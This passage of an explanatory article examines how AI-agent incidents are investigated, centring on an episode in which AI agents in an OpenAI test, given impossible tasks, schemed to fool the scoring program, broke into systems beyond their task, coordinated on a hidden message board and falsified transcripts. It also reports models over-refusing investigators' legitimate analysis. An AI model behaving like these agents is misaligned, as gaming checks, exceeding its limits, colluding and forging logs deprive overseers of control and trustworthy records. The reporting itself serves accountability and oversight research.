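The two companies made the connection by comparing records, without needing to analyze how the agents wrote or when they were active. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found, and in its own investigation it had found the name of an OpenAI server and an outside account that the agents had used for storage.

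Logs are useful only if somebody reads and understands them. On June 27, two weeks before the break-in, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity in its research systems. Staff traced it to agents in the same type of test, which were using a software repository as an improvised message board, and advised that there was no need to stop the run.

### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI then let three outside researchers examine the records. Two were from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one was from the safety organization Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents sent one another.

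These records made it possible to tell whether a person ordered the attack, which is still unknown in the case of MJ Rathbun. No person did, though the agents did get assignments from other agents. Their original instructions were to solve a test by exploiting one particular weakness in a piece of software. Many had impossible versions of the task and began looking for ways to fool the scoring program. About 1,200 agents joined the message board and roughly 700 took part in the attack, mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Their reasoning shows that they knew the attack was outside their task.

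The researchers' access had limits:

- OpenAI set the period under investigation, June 26 to July 13. The message boards that its agents had used in training since May were out of scope, as was the question of whether the attack was part of a wider pattern.
- The researchers first had two days on site. OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. The researchers state that, except where the report notes it, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to their conclusions.

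At first the researchers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied a much larger set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. To test whether this set was complete, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They estimate that the agents in their final set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. Outside investigators could ask for this test whenever a company chooses which records they see.

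Even complete logs can contain false entries. The agents expected the scoring program to read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to fake them. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain falsified entries. The researchers found only small, obvious experiments but can't rule out subtler ones. Because they had far too much text to read themselves, they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They noticed no lies in its work but weren't confident that they would have caught them.

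Wijk and colleagues also write that they knew a report like theirs might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions. They stand by their conclusions, but investigators who depend on a company's goodwill have a reason to be gentle with it.

Nine days after that report came out, outsiders published the evidence about DseWiki. OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters had reported it, according to Nolan's *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026). Gizmodo's *Another Rogue OpenAI Agent Swarm Went Undisclosed* contrasts AI with aviation and nuclear energy, where rules govern investigations, but goes too far in claiming that no legal mechanism forces AI companies to disclose autonomous hacks. The EU's AI Act and a California law in force since January 2026 require developers of the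 most capable models to report certain serious incidents. But these reports go to officials, so researchers counting incidents from public sources may never see them.

A developer might be able to search its logs for a disputed forum post and say whether its model had produced the text, without handing the logs over. This would protect customers' private conversations and could have helped with the Moltbook post about Claude and the PlayStation 2. A match would not be conclusive, since a person can ask a model to repeat a sentence, so the developer would also have to say whether the model's instructions had dictated the text. Readers would have to trust the answer of a company whose product was under suspicion.

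### Models that leave no log with their developer

Developers have no record of what people generate with open-weight models on their own computers, where anyone can download and run them. Hugging Face benefited from this during its investigation. Commercial models had refused to analyze the attack because their safety filters mistook the investigators' requests for an attacker's, so the company ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines, and none of the attack data left its systems.

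An operator who wants to hide gets the same privacy. The Iranian and Chinese influence campaigns that The New York Times described used downloadable Chinese models, so the models' developers may have had no logs to search. If an operator rents computing power, the hosting company may have records, but investigators would first have to identify it. An operator can also spread the work across several commercial models, as MJ Rathbun's did, so that each developer has records of only part of it.

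In those cases, the operator may have the only full record. MJ Rathbun's operator never released one, and a log that an operator can edit would be much weaker evidence than one kept by a developer.
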